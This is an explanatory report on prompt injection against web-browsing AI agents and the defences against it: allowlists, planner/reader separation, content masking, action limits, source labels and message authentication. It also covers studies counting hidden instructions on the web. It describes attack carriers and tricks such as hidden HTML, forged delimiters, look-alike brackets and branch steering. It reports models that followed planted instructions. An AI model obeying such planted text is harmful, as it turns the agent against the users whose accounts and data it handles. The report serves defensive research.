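Limiting an agent to the most popular sites would exclude nearly all of the web. Khodayari and colleagues searched pages from 24.8 million hosts in Common Crawl and found planted instructions on 285, or about one in 87,000. An allowlist of 10,000 hosts would exclude more than 99.9% of the hosts they searched, almost all of which had no detected instruction. The real number of affected hosts is probably higher, because the search relied on known phrases and couldn't detect cloaking, but most of the excluded sites would still be harmless. An agent's risk also differs from that of a random visit, since search manipulation can lead it to malicious pages.

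The shopper might miss a small kitchenware shop with a lower price, the manufacturer's manual, and a repair guide by someone who has taken the kettle apart. The agent could still answer using large retailers and magazines, and the shopper might not realise anything was missing. New and specialised publishers would lose readers even if they were honest.

The loss depends on the task. An agent that only moves records between two company systems loses nothing from an allowlist of two sites. Vardanyan recommends building several specialised agents of this kind, such as one that researches people on LinkedIn and has no access to email or files. An agent that compares products or looks for unusual information needs to read many more sites. Its developer can let it read unfamiliar sites while it has no access to private accounts, and apply a strict allowlist once it needs to log in, send a message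 or pay.

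## The case that cleaning pages cannot be the main defence

The visible review on the kettle page (carrier 10) gets past every filter described so far, including an allowlist that contains the shop. Deleting all reviews would stop the attack, but then the agent couldn't tell a shopper what buyers think of the kettle.

In *CELLMATE*, Meng, Feng and colleagues (2025) argue that security guarantees have to come from the system around the model. On this view, developers should expect planted text to reach some model and should design the agent so that the text can't control what the agent does. They can keep untrusted text away from the model that plans, or limit the actions that model can take.

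### Separating planning from reading

The first approach is based on the dual-LLM pattern, which the programmer Simon Willison proposed in 2023. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) explains how current systems such as CaMeL and FIDES use it. One model plans and calls tools. When a tool returns untrusted text, the software stores the text in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. A quarantined model, which has no tools, can read the text and answer questions about it. The planner can also forward an email without reading it, by naming the variable that holds it.

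This works well for tools like "send email", whose names show what they do. But a click on a shop's site might complete a purchase, reply to a review or open an advertisement, so the planner has to see the page, which contains the untrusted text. Hiding the whole page from the planner is safe but makes the agent much less useful. *Secure-CUA* (Choudhary, Christodorescu and colleagues, 2026) tested a version of CaMeL that hides the page. It succeeded in 13.17% of runs on 400 website tasks, compared with 55.12% for an undefended agent.

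### Masking the kettle review

*Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) describes a five-step method that hides only the parts of a page that the page's owner can't vouch for, such as reviews, advertisements and other companies' listings.

1. The site's owner adds an attribute to each HTML element that holds untrusted content. Nikolić and colleagues needed 15 to 30 rules per site to cover GitLab, Booking.com and Reddit.
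2. A script in the browser replaces the content of each marked element with a placeholder. It also watches for elements that the page adds later.
3. The agent receives a screenshot of the masked page, in which the menus, buttons and other trusted parts are still visible.
4. To learn something about a hidden element, the agent sends the placeholder's identifier, a question and the type of answer it will accept. The answer can be a whole number, a decimal number, a date, yes or no, or one item from a list of up to ten.
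5. The quarantined model reads that element and answers. The software discards the model's reasoning and passes on the answer only if it fits the type.

On the kettle page, a placeholder such as "review:4" replaces the planted review. If the shopper is worried about leaks, the agent can have the quarantined model check whether review 4 reports one, and accept only yes or no. The quarantined model may follow the planted instruction, but the software rejects "marmalade" because it is neither yes nor no. The attacker can at most make the answer wrong. Because the quarantined model reads each review separately, one planted review among 30 can change the number of reported leaks by at most one.

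Masking also covers invisible characters in a review (9) and words in a photo (11) if a customer supplied the photo. The shop's own product photos would stay visible.

### Tests of masking

Nikolić and colleagues first measured whether masked agents could still do their work. They built ten attack-free sites, including a bank, a forum and a web shop, with 100 tasks, half of which needed untrusted content. Agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 did about as well with masking as without it, and the median cost per task was 1.05 to 1.84 times that of the undefended agent. About 15% of tasks became cheaper, which the researchers attribute to less clutter on the page.

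They tested attacks only on a copy of GitLab, a site for managing software projects. The 12 attack goals, such as deleting a project, came from WASP, a benchmark for web agents. The original attacks no longer worked on recent models, so the researchers strengthened them. Against an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4, the attacks succeeded 17% of the time with no defence, 8% with a warning in the prompt and 0% with masking. The design is better evidence than this small test on an older model, because a number or a yes can't contain a command.

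*Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (Chow, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) independently tested the method on GitLab with Claude Sonnet 4.6. The masked agent completed 116 of 154 tasks (75.3%). None of 48 attacks succeeded against it, but none succeeded against an unmasked agent with the same model either, so this result is weak evidence about masking. The masked agent averaged 469 seconds and $4.01 per task, compared with 60 seconds and $0.16 for an unmasked browser agent, although the two averages cover different sites and step limits.

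### Planning before the page arrives

Chow and colleagues' agent, Baya, writes its whole plan before it opens the site. A model turns the user's request into a Python program that can use only a fixed set of operations for that site. A request for the highest-rated kettle under £40 becomes a search, a sort by rating and a command to add the result to the basket. Text in a review can change a value the program handles but can't add a step. In 98.2% of 627 runs, no model read any of the site's content while the program was running.

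Across three models, Baya completed 77.8% of 581 tasks on average, compared with 55.1% for an ordinary browser agent. In the attack tests, Baya never took a step towards the attacker's goal, while the browser agent did in 25.5% of cases. But the researchers had to prepare the operations for each site by hand. Baya also can't handle a task whose steps depend on what it reads, such as doing whatever an email from the user's boss requests.

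Choudhary and colleagues' system, Secure-CUA, plans one action at a time. Before each action, it sets the questions it will ask about untrusted content and how it may use the answers. If a shop owner wants to copy a review into a product's description, Secure-CUA chooses the description field and the review supplies only the text to type. Secure-CUA succeeded in 53.55% of runs, close to the undefended agent's 55.12%, but the researchers ran it only on pages without attacks.

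### Limiting actions to the task

*Prismata* describes a defence that lets the agent read some untrusted text but restricts what it can then do. For every button, link and form field, the software traces the path from the root of the DOM to that element. It gives a model only this path and the user's task, and the model decides whether the task needs the element. A planted review isn't on the path to the account settings, so it can't influence the decision to disable them.

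The software also labels content by whether it comes from the site's developers, its users, businesses that sell through it, or outside companies such as advertisers. It works down the DOM one layer at a time. When a heading such as "Reviews" or a class name such as "review-card" shows that outsiders' text follows, it labels everything below without reading further. It then removes the content that the task doesn't need and makes the rest read-only.

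If a shopper wants to reorder the kettle, Prismata can remove the reviews. If the shopper wants a summary of the reviews, the agent can still read the planted one. It couldn't obey an instruction to change the account's email address, but it could still write "marmalade" in the summary, because writing a summary is its task. Prismata also excludes fake reviews that sway a purchase from the attacks it tries to stop.

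The method depends on untrusted content rarely lying on the path to something the agent can click or fill in. In a sample of 5,664 pages, labelled with help from language models, 1,086 of 90,408 pieces of untrusted content (1.2%) lay on such a path. Only 94 of those had no earlier heading, class name or similar sign that the software could use to detect them.

The researchers tested three kinds of malicious pop-up on an agent running on GPT-5.4-mini.

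| Measure | Without Prismata | With Prismata |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | 85.5% | 0.7% |
| Tasks completed during attacks | 4.5% | 23.0% |
| Tasks completed without attacks | 29.9% | 26.6% |

Pop-ups suit this defence because it can delete them and ordinary tasks seldom need them. The results are weaker evidence about attacks in content that the agent must read. With caching, Prismata raised the estimated cost of 20 tasks from $1.11 to $1.62.

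ceLLMate, the system in Meng and colleagues' paper, applies rules to the requests that the browser sends. The site's owner publishes a list that explains what each request does, such as viewing a basket or placing an order. The software can then allow one order under $50 and block changes to the account, which a domain filter can't do because both requests go to the same site. Meng and colleagues wrote scripts that carried out 12 attacks on GitLab directly, as if an attacker fully controlled the agent. ceLLMate blocked all 12 and made pages 7.25% to 15% slower. It can't stop an agent from misusing an action that the rules permit, such as posting a malicious comment when the task involves commenting.

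The timing of a limit also matters. Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, considers agents that fix their plan in advance. Suppose that when such an agent first reads untrusted text, the software permanently withdraws every tool an attacker could misuse. Dongol proves that the attack then can't reveal more through the agent's messages than the task itself would, assuming that each planted instruction triggers a single tool call. If the software withdraws the tools later, an attack could use them first. Withdrawing them also limits legitimate work, since an agent that has read a page of reviews can no longer email a summary of them.

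### Labels and page structure

Masking protects the agent only if the labels are right. When Nikolić and colleagues deliberately left one untrusted element unmasked, the attack success rate rose from 0% to 6%, about the same as with a warning in the prompt.

Most sites have no such labels, so the researchers also had Claude Sonnet 4.5 infer them. To keep planted instructions away from this model, they replaced all the page's text with notes of its length but kept the tags and class names. Their figures imply that the model missed about 7% of the types of untrusted element on Booking.com, about 10% on GitLab and none on Reddit. *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* reports that the same approach with a smaller model, Qwen3.8-27B, missed 44.1% of untrusted free text. The paper's own system hides everything by default and reveals only what its rules identify as trusted. It missed no untrusted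 free text in the same test, because a gap in its rules hides useful content instead of exposing an attack.

All these methods need the structure that plain-text stripping removes. In the HTML, the planted review may sit inside an element with the class "review-card". After stripping, it is a paragraph like the shop's own description, and nothing reliable marks where one ends and the other begins. A heading might survive, but a customer can type a line that looks like a heading. A developer who wants both defences therefore has to mask the page before stripping it.

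### The return of the domain filter

Masking also assumes that the site's owner is honest. A dishonest owner can put an instruction in the product description and leave it unmarked, and the planner will read it. This is a serious gap because site operators supplied most of the planted instructions that Khodayari and colleagues traced. Baya and Prismata make similar assumptions about the sites they visit.

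Nikolić and colleagues suggest using masking with an allowlist of trusted sites, and less certain defences elsewhere. They note that half of all internet traffic goes to 3,000 domains, so a fairly short list could cover much of what people do. But this brings back domain filtering and its drawbacks. The small kitchenware shop with the lower price would either be off limits or lack the guarantee.

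### Questions that need a written answer

The shopper can't learn what buyers dislike about the lid from a yes or a number. Nikolić and colleagues tested 41 kinds of GitLab task, and four of them needed free text, such as a contributor's name. For these four, the quarantined model could return words, but only after the user had seen the hidden content and approved the answer. With this option, the agents completed as many tasks as they did without masking, but the researchers assumed that users would never approve a malicious answer.

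People who see many approval requests may start approving them without looking. Kolluri and colleagues reduce the number of requests by letting the user approve a source once. If a trusted colleague's email lists ten jobs, the user can approve the email instead of each action. *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* replaces some approvals with an automatic check. If an agent finds the name of a Python package in a forum post, a model that hasn't seen the post works out which name to expect, and ordinary code compares the two names. This check can confirm facts but not opinions.

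For opinions, the software can send the quarantined model's summary to the shopper without passing it through the planner. The summary might still contain "marmalade", or a false claim about the kettle, but it couldn't change what the agent does next.

### False answers of the permitted type

A wrong "yes" from the quarantined model can be enough to cause harm. Nikolić and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to invite a colleague to a project called "dotfiles". The project names are masked, so the agent goes down the list and uses the quarantined model to check whether each one is "dotfiles". If an attacker's project makes the model return "yes", the agent invites the colleague to the wrong project while following its plan exactly. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) calls this branch steering, because the attacker picks among branches the plan already contains.

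This is harder than planting a direct command because the attacker has to guess the task and get a candidate onto the list. It may not be very hard on a marketplace, where sellers know that agents come to choose a product. Nikolić and colleagues suggest asking about all the candidates at once and treating more than one yes as a sign of tampering. That would catch the false project if the real one is also on the page. It wouldn't help a shopper choosing the best kettle, because several honest sellers might also get a yes.

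## Whether flattening a page helps or misleads the model

The structure that masking needs may also help in a simpler agent, where one model reads everything. The model may be less likely to follow an instruction if the markup shows that it sits inside a comment, a transparent element or a customer's review, and stripping the markup removes that clue.

An attack's success rate is the chance that the planted instruction reaches the model multiplied by the chance that the model then obeys it. Stripping makes the instruction less likely to reach the model but may make the model more likely to obey it if it does. If an attacker picks one of the kettle page's eleven carriers at random, full stripping lets three of them through (27%), so it would do net harm only if it made the model more than 3.7 times as likely to obey. An attacker who knows that the agent strips pages would choose a carrier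 that survives, and then only the chance that the model obeys matters.

### The 5,200-run experiment

Khodayari and colleagues measured the combined effect on real pages. They picked one page for each distinct planted instruction in their collection and drew 100 of these pages at random. Thirteen models summarised every page in four views, which made 5,200 runs. The researchers read each summary to see whether the model had followed the instruction and whether it had pointed the instruction out.

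The plain text came from Beautiful Soup. The HTML view kept the tags, attributes, scripts and comments, and the raw response added the HTTP headers. The fourth view was a snapshot from Playwright, which is a text outline of the rendered page, similar to an accessibility tree, and not a picture. Each view had 1,300 runs, so the published percentages correspond to roughly these counts:

| Page view | Model obeyed | Approximate runs | Run ended in an error | Approximate runs |
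|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 3.9% | 51 | 0.7% | 9 |
| HTML | 1.1% | 14 | 20.3% | 264 |
| Rendered snapshot | 1.1% | 14 | 3.5% | 46 |
| Raw response | 0.2% | 3 | 25.8% | 335 |

Models obeyed the injected instructions about three and a half times as often when given plain text as when given HTML. Khodayari and colleagues attribute this to the loss of markup, styling and metadata, which can reveal that an instruction was in a hidden part of the page, as many were. Without them, the instructions look like ordinary content.

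The three smallest models, which have at most 8 billion parameters, followed the instruction most often. They did so in 24 of 300 plain-text runs (8.0%) and about 26 of 900 runs (3%) with the other views, which keep the page's structure. The other ten included medium and large open models, such as Mistral Small and DeepSeek V3.2, and two closed ones, GPT-5.4 and Seed 2.0 Mini. The published totals imply that these ten followed the instruction in about 27 of 1,000 plain-text runs (2.7%) and about 4 of 3,000 runs (0.1%) with the other views.

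The closed models pointed out the planted instruction in 25.1% of their runs and the small ones in 4.8%. The closed and medium-sized models kept fairly high recognition rates in all four views, including plain text. In six runs, a model identified the instruction but followed it anyway, for example by switching to German.

### Other explanations for the gap

The runs that failed because the page was too long make HTML and the raw response look safer than they are. But they probably don't explain the whole gap with plain text. For HTML to match plain text, models would have had to obey in about 37 of the 264 failed runs, or 14%. Even the small models obeyed in only 8% of their plain-text runs. The snapshot had few errors, and models obeyed as rarely with it as with HTML.

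Length could also matter in the runs that finished. A planted sentence makes up a larger share of a plain-text page than of the same page in HTML, where thousands of tokens of markup surround it, so the model may notice it more easily in plain text. The experiment changed length and structure together, so it can't separate their effects.

The views also contained different instructions. The raw response included every carrier, while Beautiful Soup normally removes headers, comments and scripts, so some of the 100 plain-text pages probably contained no planted instruction. Khodayari and colleagues don't report how many instructions remained, but any loss strengthens their case. If only 40 had remained, for example, the 51 cases of obedience would have come from 520 runs, a rate of nearly 10%.

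The snapshot is an outline of the rendered page, so it probably omits elements with display:none, which stripping keeps. Its lower rate may therefore come partly from leaving out hidden instructions rather than from any clue that helped the model recognise them.

The 1,300 runs for each view are also not independent, because all 13 models read the same 100 instructions. One persuasive instruction could account for as many as 13 of the 51 plain-text cases. The result would be more reliable with several hundred different instructions.

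Finally, every run was a single request for a summary. The models had no tools and no multi-step task, and Khodayari and colleagues note that full agents could be more or less susceptible.

### Detecting the same instruction in different formats

Chen, Zhang and colleagues removed one of these problems in *BrowseSafe++*, the October 2026 collection of paired pages, by requiring each planted instruction to appear in every view of its page. If an instruction disappeared during conversion, they moved it elsewhere on the page and tried again, dropping the pair after three failures. Differences between views therefore can't come from conversion removing the instruction. However, the test measures whether a model can detect an instruction when asked to look for one, not whether the model obeys it.

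The researchers tested 16 models on 18,350 pages, half of them clean, presented as HTML, Markdown and an accessibility tree. The table shows the F1 scores, out of 100, for five of the models.

| Model | HTML | Markdown | Accessibility tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 91.55 | 91.30 | 91.55 |
| GPT-5.5 | 89.32 | 88.96 | 89.67 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.85 | 90.07 | 90.74 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88.22 | 89.54 | 87.44 |
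| DeepSeek V3.1 | 79.06 | 70.38 | 76.25 |

GPT-6 Astra led the 16 models in every format, but the ranking below it changed with the format. GPT-5.5 beat Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 5 on HTML, but both beat it on Markdown. For these strong models, the differences between formats were only a point or two, and Markdown sometimes helped. DeepSeek V3.1 scored almost nine points lower on Markdown than on HTML.

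The effect of Markdown depended much more on the type of attack. Recall, the share of attacked pages that a detector flags, fell by only 4.17 points for instructions that openly told the model to ignore its previous ones. It fell by 13.69 to 15.91 points for three subtler types, which try to change the model's role, override its preferences or get it to use a supposedly available tool. The model can recognise an open command by its wording, but it may rely more on where the text sits to recognise a subtle one. This matters for the summarising experiment because 99% of the instructions in Khodayari and colleagues' whole collection openly tried to replace the model's task. Flattening might do more harm with subtler instructions.

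Two details of the set-up may have lowered the Markdown scores. All the views used the same detection prompt, which describes its input as HTML and lists comments and attributes among the places to check. The researchers also cut off Markdown pages at 40,000 characters, which could remove an instruction near the end of a long page. But most of the models raised fewer false alarms on Markdown than on HTML. GPT-OSS 20B wrongly flagged 30.34% of clean pages in HTML and 14.84% in Markdown, so markup can also lead a model to flag a clean page.

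Detectors caught some attacks in each view that they missed in the others. GPT-OSS 20B found 73.70% of attacks in its best single view, and 87.68% when a flag in any of the three views counted. The same method raised DeepSeek V3.1's detection rate by 9.38 points. A developer could therefore check the HTML and still give the agent plain text. Checking all three views would take three model calls per page and combine the false alarms from each. GPT-OSS 20B wrongly flagged about 35% of clean pages from the accessibility tree alone, so the combined check would wrongly flag at least that many.

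Even if markup helps a model detect an attack, the model may still follow the planted instruction while doing another task. Fifteen of the models also carried out tasks on the attacked pages. They followed the planted instruction in 11,035 cases, and in 8,182 of these (74.15%) the same model had flagged the Markdown version of the page in the detection test. Claude Sonnet 5 both flagged and followed the instruction on 19.74% of pages, compared with 1.59% for GPT-6 Astra.

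### Models that had the markup and obeyed anyway

Clues in the markup do not reliably protect models. Verma and Yadav (2025), in *Decoding Latent Attack Surfaces in LLMs*, found that hidden instructions often succeed even when the model receives the full HTML. They built 282 simple pages, such as blogs, product listings and privacy policies. Half contained an instruction in one of eight hidden places, and the other half were clean copies. Llama 4 Scout and Gemma 9B received each page's full HTML and visible text, and wrote a one-paragraph summary.

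The instruction changed the summary on 41 of 140 pages for Llama 4 Scout (29%) and 22 of 140 for Gemma 9B (16%). One meta tag made a model summarise a page of customer reviews in the voice of a pirate. All the successful injections came from four of the eight carriers.

| Carrier | Llama 4 Scout | Gemma 9B | Removed by full stripping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta description | 17 | 6 | Yes |
| HTML comment | 12 | 7 | Yes |
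| Fully transparent element | 10 | 9 | No |
| Script tag | 2 | 0 | Yes |
| Total | 41 | 22 | |

Stripping would have removed the instruction in 31 of Llama's 41 cases and 13 of Gemma's 22. For these pages, removing the carrier would have helped much more than any protection the model got from seeing it. The study can't show whether the transparent text would have worked more often after stripping, since the models never received plain text alone.

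These rates are far higher than the 1.1% that Khodayari and colleagues found with HTML. Verma and Yadav wrote the pages and instructions themselves, and neither model is close to the leading ones of late 2026. The pages were also simple, so they contained less to distract the model from the instruction.

Stronger models have made similar mistakes. *Clouding the Mirror* (Koide, Nakano and Chiba, 2026) tested whether four models could recognise imitation login pages as phishing sites, which steal passwords by posing as a known company. Each model received the HTML, a screenshot and the web address. Every model identified every page correctly when the pages contained no planted message. The researchers then put each of 25 messages in each of eight places on pages imitating ten brands, which produced 2,000 files. With a simple prompt, 39.9% of the attacks succeeded against GPT-5 and 84.7% against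 Llama 4 Maverick.

Messages in metadata, scripts, comments and invisible elements generally worked better than those the browser rendered on the page. The models could have compared the HTML with the screenshot to find that a person would never see these messages, but they didn't reliably treat the messages as suspicious. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the rendered messages were tiny, faint or inside images, and some models may have been unable to read them. Koide and colleagues also counted refusals and badly formatted answers as successful attacks, since either would disrupt an automatic phishing detector. The most effective messages falsely presented the page as something harmless, such as a university's security training, which a model could miss if it looks only for commands in suspicious places.

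### A screenshot next to the tree

Another way to restore the lost clues is to give the model a screenshot along with the text, so that it can check what a person would see. In the calendar test from *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents*, adding a screenshot to the accessibility tree did not significantly change the attack success rate (8.7% without it, 10.5% with it).

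With only about 105 runs in each group, however, the test could easily have missed a real effect. A standard 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 6 points lower with the screenshot to about 10 points higher. The attacks also weren't suited to the question, because they put a persuasive message with a link or button in text that users can edit, such as an event's location. A person could read the message too, so there was no hidden text for a screenshot to expose.

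The researchers tried HTML, the accessibility tree and screenshots, separately and together, and noticed very small differences in attack success. They left full HTML out of the formal comparison because it costs much more and quickly reaches many models' input limits. Their result gives reason to doubt that how the page is presented to the model matters much for visible attacks, but it is little evidence about hidden ones.

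### Labels for source and visibility

Defenders of plain text can reply that software could keep these clues by putting a short label before each passage, such as "customer review, visible" or "page text, hidden by a style", before it discards the markup. The tests in a visible-text filter would supply the visibility labels. Class names and other patterns in the DOM would often supply the source labels, as they did in the labelling test by Nikolić and colleagues.

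Many agents already use a cruder label. *RAISED* (2026) describes the delimiting form of spotlighting, in which software wraps every tool result in a pair of special quotation marks and the system prompt includes a rule against following instructions between them. The marks separate the page from the user's request, but they don't separate text written by the shop from text written by a customer. A model that distrusted everything between the marks equally would be unable to rely on the shop's own buttons and prices.

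An attacker can forge either kind of label, because both are text. A customer could end a kettle review with a fake closing mark and a false label that attributes the next paragraph to the shop. *Structural Role Injection in Handlebars-Templated LLM Prompts* (2026) describes a more ambitious version, in which the planted text copies the markers that a chat system uses to separate its own instructions from the user's. If the model processes the copied markers as real ones, the attacker's words appear to come from the developer.

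Websites prevent a similar trick by escaping, which replaces characters such as angle brackets with codes that a browser displays as the original characters but doesn't treat as tags. Handlebars, a tool for filling text into templates, does this by default, and developers may assume that it also protects a prompt. But escaping changes only a few characters, so a marker made of dashes or square brackets passes unaltered. Plain-text stripping can also undo the protection. If a shop has escaped the angle brackets in a review, the parser restores them when it extracts the text.

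Koide and colleagues enclosed each page between marker lines containing an unpredictable identifier, so an attacker who wrote the page beforehand couldn't know the correct closing line. They combined this with warnings about planted instructions, a list of brands' real domains and a check on the answer's format. Together these measures reduced the attack success rate from 39.9% to 0.3% for GPT-5, but only from 84.7% to 61.7% for Llama 4 Maverick. The test doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the markers.

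A model may also accept a marker that is only roughly right, because it estimates what text means instead of comparing identifiers exactly, as ordinary code can. Koide and colleagues describe false closing tags written with look-alike Unicode brackets. A browser treats these brackets as ordinary characters, but a language model may read the tags as real and conclude that the page has ended.

### Why a written label can't prove its source

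*Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) treats the problem mathematically. It distinguishes the origin a text claims for itself, the origin suggested by its position in the conversation, and an origin confirmed by something outside the text. Suppose a model must decide from the text alone whether a passage came from source A or source B. Let TV be the total variation distance between the two sources' distributions of text, which is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap. If both sources are equally likely, no method can have an error rate below (1 − TV) / 2.

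An attacker who controls the passage can copy everything about source A, including its labels. The total variation distance (TV) is then 0 and the lowest possible error rate is 50%, the same as tossing a coin. Better training can't improve on this, because the text no longer contains information about its origin.

A message authentication code avoids the limit. The trusted source uses a secret key to calculate a short tag from the text, and software with the key checks the tag outside the model's input. An attacker without the key has almost no chance of producing a valid tag, so TV is close to 1 and the error rate is close to 0. For the kettle page, the shop's server could sign its own product description but not the reviews. If the agent's software signed the complete page instead, the tag would prove only that the page came from the fetching tool, and it would cover the planted review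 as well as the shop's description.

Even a verified label, such as "verified customer review", may not change the model's behaviour if the software only adds it to the model's input. The role confusion that Ye and colleagues measured depends on a passage's style, its position and plain statements about who wrote it, all of which an attacker may control. In the Silent Egress experiment, tags that marked web content as untrusted didn't prevent any leaks from a small model. A label gives much stronger protection when software acts on it directly, for example by masking the review or withdrawing tools that could do harm.

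### An experiment that could settle the question

No existing test isolates the effect of lost structure on obedience. A better one would start with several hundred different instructions, both blatant and subtle, and confirm that each appears in every version of its page. Full agents with tools would then carry out the same tasks on these versions:

| Version of the page | What it would test |
|---|---|
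| Plain text | The effect of flattening |
| HTML | The effect of keeping the original structure |
| Plain text with harmless filler, as long as the HTML | Whether length explains the difference |
| Plain text with accurate labels | Whether labels can replace the lost structure |
| The same labels, with forged ones added by the attacker | Whether the labels withstand an attack |

Attackers would also need time to adapt their instructions to each version of the page, since an attack written for HTML may be a poor test of labelled text. The researchers would have to count failed runs separately and measure how well the agents did their normal work. They should also run unmodified pages through each conversion to learn how often an injected instruction survives. Multiplying that rate by the rate at which agents follow the surviving instructions would give the overall risk for each version.

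If the true rates were the 1.1% and 3.9% that Khodayari and colleagues found, about 500 independent runs per version would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Runs of the same instruction on several models would not count as independent.

If filler lowered the plain-text rate to the HTML rate, length would be the likely cause of the gap, and developers would have little reason to keep markup to help the model. If filler didn't lower the rate that far but accurate labels did, and forged labels did not raise it again, developers could flatten pages and keep most of the benefit of the structure.

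## Whether hidden instructions are the main danger

Plain-text stripping and visible-text filters remove text that a person wouldn't see, so they help most when attackers hide their instructions. Most people who plant instructions on the open web hide them. Hiding currently has no downside for them, because many agents read text that no visitor sees. If more agents filter out that text, attackers will have a reason to put instructions where both people and agents can read them.

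### Counts from the open web

The largest count comes from Khodayari and colleagues, who processed about half of Common Crawl's archive for October 2025. They compiled 3,963 phrases typical of planted instructions and searched 1.2 billion web addresses for them. They added matches from Censys and Shodan, two services that scan the internet for servers. Of the 31,206 matches, about half were tutorials, news articles and other text that only discussed such attacks. The remaining 15,387 were planted instructions.

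| Where the instruction was | Number | Plain-text stripping | Visible-text filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| HTTP headers | 7,887 | Removes | Removes |
| Structured data | 1,996 | Removes | Removes |
| Comments | 675 | Removes | Removes |
| Meta tags and page titles | 221 | Removes nearly all | Removes |
| HTML elements, hidden | 2,703 | Keeps most | Removes |
| HTML elements, visible | 236 | Keeps | Keeps |
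| HTML elements, impossible to check later | 1,669 | Keeps most | Unknown |

About 70% of the instructions were in parts of the response that a browser never displays. Including those in hidden elements, 87% were invisible. Only 236 instructions (1.5%) were confirmed as visible.

The 1,669 instructions that could not be checked were on pages that had changed or no longer loaded by January 2026. If all of them had been visible, the visible share would be 12%. Moderators and site owners are more likely to notice and delete visible text, so visible instructions may be more common among these 1,669 than among those that could be checked.

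The researchers also recorded the methods page authors had used to hide the text in HTML elements. A visible-text filter removes text hidden by any of these methods if it tests for that method, while stripping keeps text hidden by nearly all of them. Screenshots give more varied results.

| Hiding technique | Number | Effect of a screenshot |
|---|---|---|
| Low contrast with the background | 2,397 | Removes text only if the colours match |
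| Another element in front | 1,860 | Removes it |
| Position outside the visible window | 1,802 | Removes it until the agent scrolls |
| Text of 1 pixel or less | 1,358 | Removes it |
| Box of 1 pixel or less | 851 | Removes it |
| display:none or visibility:hidden | 281 | Removes it |
| Clipping | 108 | Removes it |
| Position behind other layers | 29 | Removes it |
| Zero opacity | 20 | Removes it |
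| Large negative offset | 20 | Removes it |

The numbers add up to far more than 2,703 because authors used more than three techniques per instruction on average. A filter can therefore miss several techniques and still catch most of the text. The contrast test alone would catch 89% of the hidden elements, but at the strict limit it also deletes much legitimate text. A page cleaner that tests only for display:none and visibility:hidden would catch 10%.

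Some of this "hidden" text was probably readable, such as grey text just below the contrast limit of 4.5 or text that a visitor could scroll to. Nobody can read text of 1 pixel or less, and if only those 1,358 elements count as hidden, 79% of all the instructions are still invisible.

In *Hidden prompts in web content*, Saxton (2026) illustrates the difference between the two defences with a small test on a single page. Saxton published a fake council page about bin collections with six instructions planted in it. Text extraction removed the instructions in the comment and the alt text, but passed on those in the display:none element, the white text, the one-pixel element and a visible note. A person saw a subscription price of £52, while the model also received an instruction to tell the user that the subscription was free.

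### Who hides instructions, and why

A few authors wrote a large share of the instructions. Khodayari and colleagues grouped the instructions into 363 templates, and 54 templates cover 95% of cases. One template appears 1,023 times on 1,018 hosts, and a header named X-LLM carries 1,022 instructions on 1,017 hosts. These are probably the same messages, in which case one widely copied server setting accounts for about half of the 2,042 affected hosts.

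Visible instructions look more common when counted by host. Among the HTML elements that the researchers could check, 8% of instructions were visible, but these occurred on about a fifth of the hosts.

Most of the instructions also weren't attempts to steal anything. The survey found 8,469 meant to produce useless output, such as random numbers, and thousands more meant to protect content or expose bots. Only 157 were meant to make a system run commands, and 13 to obtain secrets or system prompts. Site owners who want to annoy scrapers have an obvious reason to hide the message, since it would distract human readers, but their choice is weak evidence of where a thief would put an instruction.

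Fewer cases are clearly malicious, but some of these also hid their instructions from visitors, including both fraudulent sites that Zscaler described. SC Media's *Malicious websites trick AI agents into crypto payments, context poisoning* adds that the wallet behind the fake Python library had received some payments, but none for the small fee the site requested. So there is no sign that the hidden text had earned its author anything.

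Data from Unit 42 may be evidence that hidden instructions are not the main danger. According to HEAL Security, visible plain text was the most common delivery method in that data, at 37.8% of cases, followed by HTML attributes at 19.8%. HEAL Security describes the visible text as commands in page footers, where few people look, so a strict visibility test might count some of it as hidden.

### What a search for known phrases misses

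A phrase search finds the attacks that researchers have already described. In the survey by Khodayari and colleagues, 99% of the instructions openly tried to replace the model's task, but many of the search phrases were commands of that kind. The search could miss instructions that were worded more subtly, written in most languages other than English, or placed inside images.

*BrowseSafe++* shows some of the other types of instruction. Chen, Zhang and colleagues took most of its instructions from pages that a deployed browser agent had read, and found them with a classifier as well as phrase patterns. Only 4,180 of the 38,675 instructions (11%) belong to the type that tells a model to ignore its earlier instructions. Attempts to change the model's role (9,672) and chains of several steps (8,578) were more common. The two studies sort instructions differently, so their percentages aren't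 directly comparable, but the gap is large.

Agents also read pages outside the open web. Common Crawl skips pages behind a login and most social media. About a quarter of the instructions that *BrowseSafe++* took from live pages were in shared documents, email, social profiles and social feeds. On such pages an attacker often controls only the text of a message or post, not the headers, metadata or style sheets, so visible text may be the easiest place to put an instruction.

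### Google's scan and the rise in malicious cases

In April 2026, Google published its own scan of Common Crawl, whose monthly snapshots contain two to three billion pages. Software first searched for common phrases. Google's Gemini model then classified each suspicious passage as either part of the page's subject or out of place, and people reviewed the results.

Many of the instructions were pranks, such as requests to change an assistant's tone. Others asked for extra context in summaries, promoted a business or tried to keep AI systems away. One sent AI readers to a page that never finished loading. A small number tried to steal data or delete files. These were crude, and Google found few signs that attackers were using the more advanced methods security researchers had published in 2025.

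The malicious category nevertheless grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google gives no underlying counts, so the increase could represent a small number of pages, and three months is a short time to establish a trend. Google expects attacks to become more common and more sophisticated, because agents are now more capable and therefore more valuable targets, and because attackers can automate their work.

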